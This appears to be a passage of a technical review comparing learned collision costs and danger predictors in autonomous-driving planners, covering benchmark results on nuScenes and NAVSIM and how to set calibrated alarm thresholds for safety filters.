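On recorded drives, 1.78% of P3's plans led to a collision within 5 seconds, compared with 5.22% for NMP. The difference has several possible causes, including that P3 checks the whole area under the car while NMP looks up only the cost at its centre. A version of P3 that forecast individual vehicles' paths instead of occupancy had a collision rate of 2.21%, which suggests that forecasting occupancy accounts for a modest part of the gain. In 80 simulated scenes with hidden vehicles that did not give way, the occupancy version collided in 9.8% of runs and the path-forecasting version in 18.5%.

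#### Driving without a detailed map

MP3 (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) predicts the road layout from sensor data instead of using a detailed map. It also predicts how occupancy moves. If the chance that an object moves into a given cell is 0.3 from one nearby cell and 0.2 from another, the cell's new occupancy probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. As in P3, the planner's collision cost is the highest occupancy probability among the cells the car would cover.

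In the MP3 paper's tests on recorded drives, MP3's collision rate within 5 seconds was 2.07%, compared with 5.18% for NMP. In 164 difficult simulated scenes, MP3 completed 74% without a collision or other serious error, and NMP completed 23%. This larger gap is mainly due to NMP leaving the intended route, which it did in 64% of the scenes. A version of NMP that received turning instructions still left the route in 48%. MP3 drove 1,037 metres per collision, and the original NMP drove 332.

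#### Combining occupancy with a cost volume

In *ST-P3*, Hu, Chen and colleagues use cameras instead of laser scans and sum three costs for each path: one from predicted occupancy, one from a learned cost volume, and one from comfort and progress. They include the cost volume because nobody can write rules for every road situation, but limit its values so that it cannot dominate the total.

After choosing the lowest-cost path, ST-P3 adjusts it with another network that uses the front camera, mainly to respond to traffic lights. The planner does not score the adjusted path with the cost function. In an ablation, the adjustment reduced the collision rate from 0.85% to 0.51%, so it seems to help on average. But the car follows the adjusted path, and a person inspecting the cost volume can see only why the planner chose the original one.

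### UniAD's adjustment at run time

In UniAD (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*), a network outputs six points that the car should reach over the next 3 seconds, without using a cost volume. An optimiser then moves these points away from cells that UniAD predicts will be occupied, while keeping them close to the original path. It gives avoiding obstacles a weight of 5 and staying close to the path a weight of 1.

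During training, UniAD also uses a collision loss that penalises overlap between the car's planned position and other vehicles. The loss repeats this check with the car enlarged by 0.5 and 1 metre, at lower weights, to encourage some clearance.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that UniAD's optimiser, which moves paths away from occupied cells, makes them cross road boundaries more often because it does not use the map. *LaWanle* (2026) found the same problem in later tests. When the optimiser moved a point by more than a metre, it took the path off the drivable area 4.6% of the time and brought it back only 0.6% of the time. UniAD also predicts the drivable area, but the optimiser does not use that prediction.

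### Collision results and their limits

These are the main results on recorded drives:

| Planner | Test data | Horizon | Collision rate | NMP in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMP | 1,000 North American scenes | 3 s | 0.78% | – |
| P3 | 1,500 scenes | 5 s | 1.78% | 5.22% |
| MP3 | 1,000 scenes | 5 s | 2.07% | 5.18% |
| ST-P3 | nuScenes, a public dataset | 3 s | 1.27% | 2.34% |
| UniAD | nuScenes | Average of 1, 2 and 3 s | 0.31% | – |

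The rates in different rows are not comparable, even for the two planners tested on nuScenes. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) explains that ST-P3 and UniAD use different protocols, and gives UniAD's rate at 3 seconds, not averaged over time, as 0.71%. The protocol can affect the rate more than the planner does. In *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the planner GenAD has an average collision rate of 0.40% under UniAD's protocol and 0.17% under ST-P3's.

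A planner with low collision rates on recorded drives may still be unable to handle emergencies. UniAD collided in 88.6% of runs in NeuroNCAP, a set of simulated near-crash scenarios, according to *ImagiDrive* (2025).

### What a person can read from the pictures

A cost volume can show which routes a planner treats as open. In the van example, low costs behind the van and in the left lane would show that both braking and overtaking are reasonable. But the volume does not show whether a cell's cost is high because a vehicle will be there, because driving there breaks a rule, or simply because the human drivers went elsewhere.

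NMP's pictures also include boxes around detected vehicles, but these don't necessarily explain the costs, because separate heads produce the boxes and the costs. NMP can place a box perfectly around a van and still assign low costs to the cells beneath it.

Large parts of a cost volume receive little direct training. NMP's seven grids contain nearly 2 million costs, but each training scene directly adjusts only the 14 or so along the human's path and the worst alternative. The network has to generalise to the rest. Low predicted costs are therefore weak evidence that an area is safe if few sampled paths have crossed it, even when those costs look smooth and plausible.

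Occupancy maps have a clearer meaning, but they also omit information. If a car is equally likely to go straight or turn left, the map shows 0.5 in both places. Two separate cars, each with a 50% chance of appearing, would produce the same map, even though they could block both places at once. Hu, Yang and colleagues argue that a planner cannot practically model how vehicles interact without the identity of each vehicle.

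Box-based detection can leave out uncertain objects entirely. UniAD discards newly detected objects with a confidence below 0.4, so it would drop a possible cyclist scored at 0.35. P3 has no such cutoff, so even a small occupancy probability adds to a path's cost.

Conversely, the planner can use information that is missing from the detector's output. In one UniAD example, the detector missed a fast car approaching a junction and a stationary car waiting there. The planner's attention map, which shows how strongly it uses each part of the scene, still had high values at both locations. Hu, Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness. It suggests that the planner can respond to vehicles the detector misses, but it does not show that the planned path will avoid them.

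### Learned costs in current planners

Several planners from 2026 still use learned costs or occupancy. *Risk-Aware Occupancy* adds a map of risky areas to GenAD, which reduced GenAD's average collision rate on nuScenes from 0.40% to 0.26%. *PLAN-S* trains a cost map cell by cell instead of ranking whole paths. This raised the planner's overall score on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, from 88.3 to 89.1, but a hand-written cost map did slightly better at 89.4. The learned map scored 17.2 points higher than the hand-written one in hard scenes, but lower in easy and medium scenes.

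Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, also use learned costs but avoid a dense grid, which they argue wastes training on places the car cannot reach. Their network samples 512 drivable paths in 16 groups of similar manoeuvres, and predicts a cost from 0 to 100 for each path at each time under six possible futures. The planner uses the highest cost among these futures for the first second, and the probability-weighted average cost after that.

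The planner then averages the controls within each group, giving lower-cost paths more weight. Grouping makes the averaged path less likely to hit an obstacle, which is also a risk with SafeDreamer's planner. However, the planner does not predict a new cost for the averaged path.

Designers can also override the learned costs at run time. If an external signal indicates a red light, the planner can set the cost of entering the junction to 100 without retraining. In one example, a competing planner, SparseDrive, generated only paths that entered the junction, so rescoring them could not have produced a legal choice.

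#### Do the costs separate safe paths from unsafe ones?

Abouelazm and colleagues also tested how well the costs identify danger. They used ROC-AUC, the same ranking measure that *SafeDojo* reports for its safety head, and counted a path as unsafe if it led to a collision or left the drivable area. They trained the same planner with different ranking losses on nuScenes, then tested it there and on 2.6 hours of driving in Germany:

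| Ranking loss | nuScenes: AUC | nuScenes: collisions | Germany: AUC | Germany: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMP style | 0.70 | 0.33% | 0.59 | 0.84% |
| ST-P3 style | 0.79 | 0.12% | 0.61 | 0.83% |
| New, distance margin only | 0.71 | 0.20% | 0.56 | 1.71% |
| New, safety margin only | 0.87 | 0.11% | 0.66 | 1.48% |
| New, both margins | 0.86 | 0.07% | 0.63 | 0.68% |

On the German roads, the best AUC was only 0.66 (random guessing gives 0.5), yet the planner with both margins had a collision rate of just 0.68%. A planner with a poor danger score can still avoid most collisions because only its final path needs to be safe, and staying close to what a human would do usually ensures that. The version with the best AUC had more than twice as many collisions in Germany as the planner with both margins, probably because it had learned less about which safe paths humans prefer. A low collision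 rate is therefore poor evidence that a planner's costs could be used to warn of danger.

#### What has replaced cost maps elsewhere

Many newer planners output a path directly, as UniAD does, or score a fixed set of paths without building a cost grid. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes UniAD as a turning point and traces the later move to VAD and VADv2, which represent roads and vehicles as compact sets of lines and objects instead of dense grids. VADv2 also predicts probabilities for possible plans.

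Hu, Yang and colleagues argue for moving away from cost-based planning because its performance depends heavily on hand-tailored costs and on which paths the planner samples. Planners with learned costs can still be competitive. In the German test, Abouelazm and colleagues' planner had a lower collision rate (0.68%) than Alpamayo 1.5 (0.87%), a vision-language driving model with more than 100 times as many parameters. But Alpamayo stayed closer to the human drivers' paths, with an average error of 1.5 metres against 2.3.

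## Collision scores for candidate trajectories in driving

Cost volumes like NMP's rank paths but do not give the probability of a collision. Some planners instead score a set of candidate trajectories with a separate trained head for each driving rule. The heads predict whether each candidate would cause a collision, leave the drivable area or come too close to another vehicle, and how much progress and comfort it would offer. A rule-based simulator supplies the labels, so the collision head learns to predict whether the candidate would collide in simulation.

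### Hydra-MDP

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, described the planner that won the first challenge on the NAVSIM benchmark, in a field of 143 teams. It works as follows:

1. Sample 700,000 four-second trajectories from recorded drives and group them into 8,192 clusters. The cluster centres become a fixed vocabulary of candidates for every scene.
2. In each training scene, simulate every candidate using the true map and the true positions of other road users, and score it on each rule.
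3. Train one head per rule to predict these scores from camera images and laser scans, using binary cross-entropy.
4. Train another head to predict how closely each candidate resembles the human driver's path.
5. On the road, combine the predicted scores and follow the best candidate.

NAVSIM has about 103,000 training scenes, so step 2 requires more than 800 million short simulations. These simulations give the collision head examples of crashes in scenes where the human driver never came close to crashing.

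The planner picks the candidate with the lowest value of

−[ w₁ ln S_im + w₂ ln S_NC + w₃ ln S_DAC + w₄ ln(5 S_TTC + 2 S_C + 5 S_EP) ].

S_im is the predicted similarity to the human's path. The other scores run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good): S_NC for causing no collision, S_DAC for staying in the drivable area, S_TTC for time to collision, S_C for comfort and S_EP for progress. The time-to-collision label is 0 if, at any moment, holding the car's speed and heading would soon lead to a collision.

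#### A fast plan with a middling collision score

Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist or wait behind. Both plans have the same scores for comfort (1), drivable area and similarity to the human's path. The other scores, which are invented, are these:

| Predicted score | Overtake | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Time to collision | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Progress | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 5 S_TTC + 2 S_C + 5 S_EP | 9.75 | 8.75 |

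Compared with waiting, overtaking lowers the score by w₂ × ln(0.98/0.60), or 0.49 w₂, on the collision term and raises it by w₄ × ln(9.75/8.75), or 0.11 w₄, on the last term. The car therefore waits if w₄ is less than about 4.5 times w₂. With w₂ = 0.5, it waits when w₄ = 1 but overtakes when w₄ = 5, despite a predicted 40% chance of a collision.

Both settings are within the ranges that Zhenxin Li and colleagues report as typical of the best weights they found by trying many combinations. The formula also has the penalty-weight problem. It has no cost limit, so enough progress can outweigh a poor collision score.

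### From nuScenes to NAVSIM

The collision rates of ST-P3 and UniAD on nuScenes come from open-loop tests, in which the car never follows the planned path. The planner computes a path from recorded sensor data, and the researchers compare it with the human driver's path and with the recorded positions of other vehicles.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* showed that a planner can score well on an open-loop test without using images. Its small network, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's speed, acceleration, turning angle and driving command. Ego-MLP's average collision rate was 0.37%, the same as for a version of UniAD that uses cameras, and its paths were slightly closer to the human driver's. An earlier network, AD-MLP, had obtained similar results from the car's motion and past positions.

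The main reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. Planners that use cameras learned the same shortcut. When the researchers gave the planner VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths barely changed. Ego-MLP crossed road boundaries in 2.9% of cases, compared with 1.6% for UniAD, but the standard test did not measure this.

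*NAVSIM* (2024) removed scenes in which a car could score above 80 out of 100 by holding its speed and heading, and scenes in which the human driver scored below 80. This cut the score for holding speed and heading from 79 to 22. On the remaining scenes, a network like Ego-MLP scored 66, while planners that used cameras scored about 84.

The other change was to simulate the plan. A controller steers a simple model of the car along the planned trajectory for 4 seconds, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the PDM score:

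PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

The letters stand for the same rules as in Hydra-MDP's formula, but here the scores are measured instead of predicted. Colliding with a road user or leaving the drivable area reduces the scene's score to zero, while hitting a static object halves it.

Even this formula lets progress offset collision risk. A car that stands still when it has room to drive on scores 7/12, or 58 out of 100, while an otherwise perfect plan with a 40% chance of a collision has an expected score of 60.

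#### What the NAVSIM score can show

The simulation is still non-reactive. The planner decides once, and other drivers do not brake or make room for it. *NAVSIM* compared the PDM scores of 151 planners with their results in closed-loop simulation, where a planner responds repeatedly as the situation changes. The PDM score tracked those results better than a score based on distance from the human's path, but a high PDM score did not guarantee a high closed-loop score.

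NAVSIM also ignores collisions for which the car is not at fault, including most rear-end collisions. Results from *AETHER* (2026), a simulator built from reconstructed scenes, support this choice for replayed traffic. When the other vehicles could react instead of replaying their recordings, not-at-fault collisions fell by 0.28 per episode, while at-fault collisions showed no clear change. Of 200 not-at-fault collisions under replay, 98% were rear-end, and the tested car had braked hard beforehand in only 6%. Most were probably artefacts of recorded cars that could not slow down. However, a head trained on at-fault labels gets little training signal about danger from behind.

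Hydra-MDP learns to predict the same subscores that NAVSIM measures, so a high score partly reflects how well it has learned the benchmark's rules. With the same vocabulary, a planner trained only to imitate humans scored 80.9. Adding heads for collision, drivable area, time to collision and comfort raised the score to 83.0. Tuning the weights then raised it to 85.7, and adding a progress head raised it to 86.5. A version trained to predict the overall score scored only 80.2, which supports using separate heads. Tuning the weights raised the drivable-area score from 91.7 to 96.1, but the no-collision score only from 97.9 to 98.1.

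### WoTE scores a predicted future

Hydra-MDP's heads receive features of the present scene and a candidate trajectory, but no explicit prediction of the consequences. *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WoTE, which predicts the consequences before scoring. WoTE encodes the present scene as a latent state, a small bird's-eye grid of features. For each of 256 candidates, a world model takes this state and the trajectory and predicts the latent state after 2 seconds, then after 4 seconds. The scoring heads take the present state and both predicted states as input.

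A recording contains only one future, so it cannot show what would have followed from the other 255 trajectories. WoTE therefore used a simulator to generate a bird's-eye map of roads, vehicles and pedestrians for each candidate, and trained the world model to predict it. The simulator also supplied the rule scores. WoTE evaluates all the candidates in 19 milliseconds because the grid is so small.

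The main ablation used shorter training runs than the final system:

| Version | No-collision score | Drivable-area score | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory, no scoring | 96.4 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Scoring from the present state | 97.1 | 92.9 | 83.2 |
| Scoring from present and predicted states | 98.0 | 94.7 | 85.6 |

Adding the predicted future improved the score about as much as adding trajectory scoring had. When the world model skipped the intermediate step and predicted 4 seconds ahead directly, the score was 84.0, only 0.8 above the version with no predicted future.

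Another ablation is less favorable to the collision head. The planner's no-collision score was 96.5 when it chose trajectories by the simulator-trained scores alone, 97.9 when it chose only by predicted similarity to a human driver, and 98.0 when it used both. Predicted similarity to a human was thus a better guide to avoiding collisions than the heads trained on the simulator's rules, although those heads were better at keeping the car on the road.

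After full training, WoTE scored 88.3 on NAVSIM. Yingyan Li and colleagues also tested it on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Adding trajectory scoring to an existing planner raised its success rate there from 30.0% to 31.4%, about three more routes. This is weak evidence that the NAVSIM gains carry over.

### NAVSIM v2 and closed-loop tests

A four-second test from a recorded position can't show whether a planner recovers from its own small errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) addressed this with NAVSIM v2 in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Before testing any planner, they rendered camera views from positions up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver was after 4 seconds, and from positions further ahead or behind. The planner plans once from the real images, then again from each rendered view. Views close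 to the end of its first plan count most, and the final score is the product of the scores from the two stages.

Other vehicles in v2 react to the car, but pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. The extended score, EPDMS, adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running a red light, as well as measures of lane keeping and further measures of comfort. A violation does not lower the score if the human driver also committed it in the same scene.

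Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for a single stage. All the planners received the true positions of other road users, so the comparison doesn't cover errors in interpreting images.

There is some evidence that open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving performance for planners that use sensors. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight planners on NAVSIM v1 and Bench2Drive and found a rank correlation of 0.90. Distance from the human's path had no significant correlation with driving performance. Some planners ranked differently on the two benchmarks. DriveSuprim, for example, came first on NAVSIM but second on Bench2Drive. A high correlation across eight planners of widely varying quality also doesn't show that the score can separate the best ones.

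### The strongest planners of 2026

*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents DriveSTA, which has the highest NAVSIM v1 score in the paper's comparison. DriveSTA generates 64 candidate trajectories for the scene instead of using a fixed vocabulary, refines them, and scores each with six heads. It combines the predictions using the benchmark's own formula, so it doesn't need tuned weights as Hydra-MDP does. For training, the researchers bent, stretched and shortened the human driver's path in each scene and simulated the resulting paths. About 49% of these paths had a perfect score and 34% scored zero.

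*CLOVER* (2026) and DrivoR, the planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026), also generate candidates and score them from present observations. *DriveFuture* (2026) instead uses predicted future latent states to guide plan generation, and WA-JEPA predicts future latent states and the car's actions together. The table gives their scores as Rao, Tang and colleagues report them. "Scale" marks versions trained with extra simulated data.

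| Planner | Predicts the future when planning | v1 | v2, ordinary scenes | v2, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSTA-Scale | No | 95.6 | 91.3 | 56.1 |
| DrivoR-Scale | No | 94.6 | – | 54.6 |
| CLOVER | No | 94.5 | 90.4 | 48.3 |
| WA-JEPA | Yes | 91.8 | 91.7 | – |
| DriveFuture | Yes | 90.7 | 89.9 | 55.5 |

DriveSTA-Scale's v2 scores are for a version without refinement. Two other planners are close to the top. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reached 95.5 on v1 with its largest training set, and DriveZero-Scale scored 95.3 on v1 and had the highest score on the hard scenes, 57.1.

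Planners that predict the future trail on v1 but do well on v2. WA-JEPA has the best score on the ordinary scenes, and DriveFuture has the best score on the hard ones among planners trained without extra data. These systems differ in too many ways for their scores to show that predicting the future helps, so WoTE's ablation remains better evidence of that.

Differences of a few tenths mean little. Three training runs of TransFuser, an older planner, scored from 83.3 to 84.4. DriveSTA's results come from one training run per version, and the researchers chose which checkpoint to report by its score on the test itself. *S2Planner* (2026) notes that NAVSIM v1 has no standard validation set for choosing checkpoints.

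Several planners now match or exceed the human drivers' overall score of 94.8 without scoring higher on safety. The humans scored 100 both for avoiding collisions and for staying on the drivable area, partly because NAVSIM had removed scenes where they scored badly. DriveSTA-Scale scored slightly lower on these two measures, at 99.3 and 99.1, but scored 93.4 on progress, compared with 87.5 for the humans.

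The tests with more feedback leave much more room for improvement. On the hard scenes of v2, DriveSTA-Scale's no-collision score was 99.1 from real images and 94.4 from rendered views. The researchers also tested it in HUGSIM, which *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) describes as a photorealistic simulator where other vehicles react and each plan changes what the car sees next. There it completed an average of 56% of each route and scored 46.7 out of 100, the best result in the comparison.

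### How accurate are the collision heads?

Few studies directly measure how well collision heads predict collisions. The Hydra-MDP and WoTE papers report driving scores but no precision, recall or calibration for the collision head. Staged tests also usually count crashes, which evaluates the whole planner. *AETHER*, for example, scripts pedestrians and riders to cross the car's lane and records how often the car hits them.

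#### Bad choices from good candidates

DriveSTA provides indirect evidence. In the version without refinement, the best of the 64 candidates scored 99.8 on average, while the one the planner selected scored 95.1. The planner selected a plan with a score of zero in 1.65% of scenes, or about 200 of 12,146. At most 0.22% of scenes can have had no candidate above zero, because each such scene would add a zero to the best-candidate average. So in most of the 200 failures, the planner rejected a better plan. Part of the gap between the two averages is unavoidable, since the benchmark picks the best candidate with knowledge of what happened next.

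The scorer's accuracy also depended on which candidates it had trained on. Rao, Tang and colleagues gave the same sets of candidates to two scorers, one trained on unrefined candidates and the other on refined ones. On unrefined candidates, the plans selected by the first scorer scored 94.4 and those selected by the second scored 93.9. On refined candidates, the figures were 93.5 and 94.7. A designer who changes the trajectory generator may therefore need to retrain the heads, just as a safety critic may need retraining for a new task policy.

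Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, tried to improve the heads by training them on more near misses. They shifted the human driver's path sideways towards the edge of the road, or forwards until the front bumper was anywhere from half a metre short of the vehicle ahead to a metre past the point of contact. They then trained new scorers for two existing planners without changing the planners.

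For one of them, MeanFuser, the share of scenes in which the scorer chose a plan that hit something or left the road fell from 3.70% to 3.35%. Almost all of the gain came from staying on the road, as the collision rate fell only from 1.70% to 1.65%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen trajectories helped less, so closeness to the boundary seems to matter more than the amount of data. Similarly, including more of DriveSTA's simulated successes and failures when training it on real scenes did not improve it.

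#### A direct measurement

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) evaluated a collision predictor in *CorrectionPlanner*. Their planner proposes half a second of movement at a time, and a critic predicts whether a collision will follow within a short horizon. If the critic's output exceeds a threshold, the planner proposes another movement, taking the rejected ones into account. The critic learned from driving simulated in a world model. It receives the tracked positions of road users, so it need not find them in images.

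The table gives results on recorded Waymo scenes, with up to five corrections per step. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of collisions that the critic flagged.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Average warning | Collision rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21% | 93% | 3.7 s | 1.47% | 77.5% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 74% | 2.1 s | 1.68% | 94.2% |
| 0.80 | 87% | 31% | 1.0 s | 2.00% | 94.7% |

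Without corrections at run time, the planner had a collision rate of 2.20% and progress of 95.0%. At the middle threshold, the critic prevented about a quarter of the collisions with little loss of progress, even though it missed 26% of collisions. But a small change in the threshold made it either miss most collisions or raise mostly false alarms.

The critic's outputs are also poorly calibrated as probabilities. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 adds about 19 correct alarms and 315 false ones for every 100 collisions, so an output between these two values was followed by a collision only about 6% of the time. Guo and colleagues name better calibration as future work.

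Some collision scores represent how close the car would come to another road user, rather than the probability of a crash. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) labels a gap of more than 1 metre as safe and a gap below 0.1 metres as a collision, with the score changing linearly in between. A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a gap of 0.55 metres, and a designer who treated it as a 50% chance of a crash would set the wrong threshold.

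## Missed harms, false alarms and calibrated thresholds

A designer must set the threshold at which a danger score triggers an alarm. At any threshold, the predictor can miss harmful steps and raise alarms on safe ones, and a single accuracy figure may not show how often it makes each type of error.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose harm occurs on 1 step in 100, and a predictor catches 95% of harmful steps but also raises an alarm on 2% of safe ones. In 10,000 steps, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful steps and raises 198 false alarms on the 9,900 safe ones. Only 95 of its 293 alarms are right, or about a third. The table compares it with a useless predictor that rates every step safe:

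| Measure | Meaning | Useful predictor | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-harm rate | Share of harmful steps rated safe | 5% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of safe steps rated harmful | 2% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are right | 32% | No alarms |
| Accuracy | Share of all steps rated correctly | 98% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the accuracy on harmful steps and on safe steps | 96.5% | 50% |
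| F1 | 2 × precision × share caught / (precision + share caught) | 0.48 | 0 |

The useless predictor has higher accuracy than the useful one but lower balanced accuracy, which gives the harmful and safe classes equal weight however rare harm is. Its F1 score is also lower, but only if "harmful" is the positive class. With "safe" as the positive class, as in the published scores for the latent safety filter's simulated car, the useless predictor would score 0.995 and the useful one 0.990.

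*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes a real experiment in which a robot had to keep a pan of wax from overheating. A classifier that detected overheating from encoded colour images had an accuracy of 87% but a balanced accuracy of 63%. In a test of predictions up to 16 steps ahead, the F1 score was 0.90 with "safe" as the positive class, but the published proportions imply that only 36% of the alarms were correct and that the predictor missed 18% of the unsafe cases.

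Precision also depends on how common harm is in the test data. The predictor in the table would have a precision of 98% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and safe steps, but under 5% on one where 1 step in 1,000 was harmful. Its missed-harm and false-alarm rates would be the same in both tests. Even a false-alarm rate of 2% per step can be a nuisance, because it produces about 20 false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps.

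These measures don't show whether a predictor is calibrated, meaning that its scores are accurate as probabilities. For example, about 10% of the steps that a calibrated predictor rates at 10% turn out to be harmful. A planner that adds up predicted costs and compares them with a cost limit needs calibration, while an alarm needs only a good ranking. A predictor that outputs 1% for every step in the example is perfectly calibrated but does not rank them. Halving every output of a calibrated predictor keeps the ranking the same but makes the predicted costs half what they should be.

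### From error rates to chosen plans

A missed-harm rate measured on held-out data is an average over the harmful cases in those data, but a planner chooses plans by their reward. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, using a predictor with the error rates above. The predictor rejects 95 of the harmful plans and 18 of the safe ones. Of the 887 plans that remain, 5 are harmful, so a random choice among them would be harmful 0.6% of the time. But if the harmful plans are shortcuts that earn more reward than any safe plan, the planner is certain to choose one of those five.

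Reducing the missed-harm rate can still leave a high chance of failure, because one missed shortcut is enough to cause it. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 harmful plans gets through is 99% at a missed-harm rate of 5%, 63% at 1% and 10% at 0.1%.

The same thing happens when the planner minimises a predicted quantity instead of applying a threshold. Like a policy that relies on a safety critic, it tends to pick options whose predicted values are too low. *SAFER* (2026) relates this to the optimizer's curse, a result from decision theory. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) adds that when prediction errors are large, a bigger search mostly lowers the predicted cost, not the real one. Wang and colleagues distinguish this effect, which comes from the planner's own search, from encountering an unfamiliar state.

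#### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect by carrying out a planner's current plan after each round of its search. The planner used DINO-WM, a released world model, to get a simulated agent through a door between two rooms. In each of 30 rounds, it sampled 300 action sequences and looked for those whose predicted outcome was closest to a goal image. This distance measures task success, not safety, but the planner minimises it just as it would a predicted cost.

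The plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The planner solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plans failed on 64 of them. The predicted distance separated these failed plans from successful ones about as well as guessing, with a ROC-AUC of 0.51.

Tian and colleagues tried thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that earlier plans had solved; in the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced this failure rate on the two-room task from 52% to 37%. A better remedy was a small separate network that computes the total action needed to move between consecutive predicted states. When the planner also had to keep its actions consistent with these totals,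 it solved 76% of the problems after 30 rounds.

A common remedy for safety critics is to raise their danger estimates. Wu and colleagues replace the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound, which is higher where the estimate is uncertain. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains two critics and uses the higher of their danger estimates. Both methods make it less likely that a single mistakenly low estimate determines the choice of action, but they also make the agent more cautious. Neither helps when all the estimates confidently miss a harm.

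### Setting a threshold by rank

Conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold that comes with a bound on missed harms. Despite its name, it doesn't turn scores into correct probabilities. It needs only harmful cases held out from the predictor's training data.

Suppose a designer has 99 harmful cases and wants the system to miss at most 2% of new ones. The predictor gives each case a danger score, and the three lowest scores are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.19. The designer sets the threshold at the second-lowest score, so the system raises an alarm at any score of 0.11 or more. If a new harmful case comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The system misses it only if it ranks lowest or second-lowest, which has a probability of 2 in 100.

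In general, with n harmful cases and a target of δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = δ(n + 1), rounded down,

and the chance of accepting a new harmful case is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. If k is zero, there are too few cases to set a threshold. A target of 2% needs at least 49 harmful cases and a target of 0.1% needs 999, which can be hard to collect when harm is rare or expensive.

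#### What the bound leaves open

The proof requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition, but 99 consecutive images of three crashes do not, because images from one crash resemble each other more than they resemble images from the next crash.

The bound does not limit false alarms. It holds even for a predictor that outputs random numbers, but the threshold would then raise an alarm on about 98% of safe cases. Real predictors do better, though they can still raise many false alarms. With a 2% target, the maze filters that Mootz and colleagues compared blocked between 16% and 32% of safe actions.

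A threshold calibrated to a 2% missed-harm rate achieves that rate only on average over possible calibration sets, and a designer has only one set. With 99 independent cases and no tied scores, the true missed-harm rate is above 2% for about 41% of calibration sets and above 4% for about 9%. The designer can't tell from the 99 scores alone whether theirs is one of these sets.

The bound also averages over kinds of harm. If a tenth of the harmful cases involve glass, a filter could meet the 2% target while accepting 20% of the glass cases and none of the others.

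Finally, the bound applies to a harmful case drawn at random, not to one a planner has selected. In the earlier example with 100 harmful plans, a 2% missed-harm rate would let two through on average, and the planner would choose one of them if it earned the most reward.

### Warnings from 25 unsafe flights

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) built a warning system for quadcopters from very few examples. A person watches simulated flights and stops any that become unsafe, and the system stores the state at which each was stopped. During a new flight, the system measures the distance from the current state to the nearest stored unsafe state and to the nearest safe one, and raises an alarm if the unsafe state is close enough relative to the safe one.

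To set the threshold, the method scores each stored unsafe state against the other unsafe states and ranks the results. Feldman and colleagues prove that this gives the usual bound without setting cases aside for calibration. Each unsafe flight contributes only the state where it stopped, so the bound applies to whole flights. On average, at most a share ε of the flights that become unsafe do so without a warning. With 25 unsafe flights, the lowest possible ε is 1/26, or about 4%.

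The system was tested on a simulated quadcopter whose planner did not know about four obstacles and collided in 52% of flights. Over 20 repetitions, each with 25 new collisions and 500 test flights, the rate of collisions that came without a warning stayed within the bound. The method also worked on camera images from a quadcopter flying through a gate, using 30 unsafe flights. There, PCA, a simple linear compression of the images, led to fewer false alarms than a neural autoencoder or CLIP, a large pretrained image encoder.

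Another test changed where the flights started. When all the calibration flights came from one half of the room, the missed-harm rate rose well above the 5% target as more test flights started in the other half. The rate stayed near 5% when a quarter of the calibration data came from that other half. Including a few examples of each kind of failure therefore seems to matter more than getting their proportions right.

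#### When the planner avoids the alarms

The obvious next step is to have the planner avoid every state that would raise an alarm. Feldman and colleagues tried this, and the results are the clearest evidence of how selection undoes a calibrated threshold. They set ε at 10% and flew 50 simulated flights with each method:

| Method | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 52% |
| Planner must stay out of the flagged region | 32% |
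| Planner pays a penalty for entering it | 30% |
| Safety critic, with recovery by lowest predicted risk | 50% |
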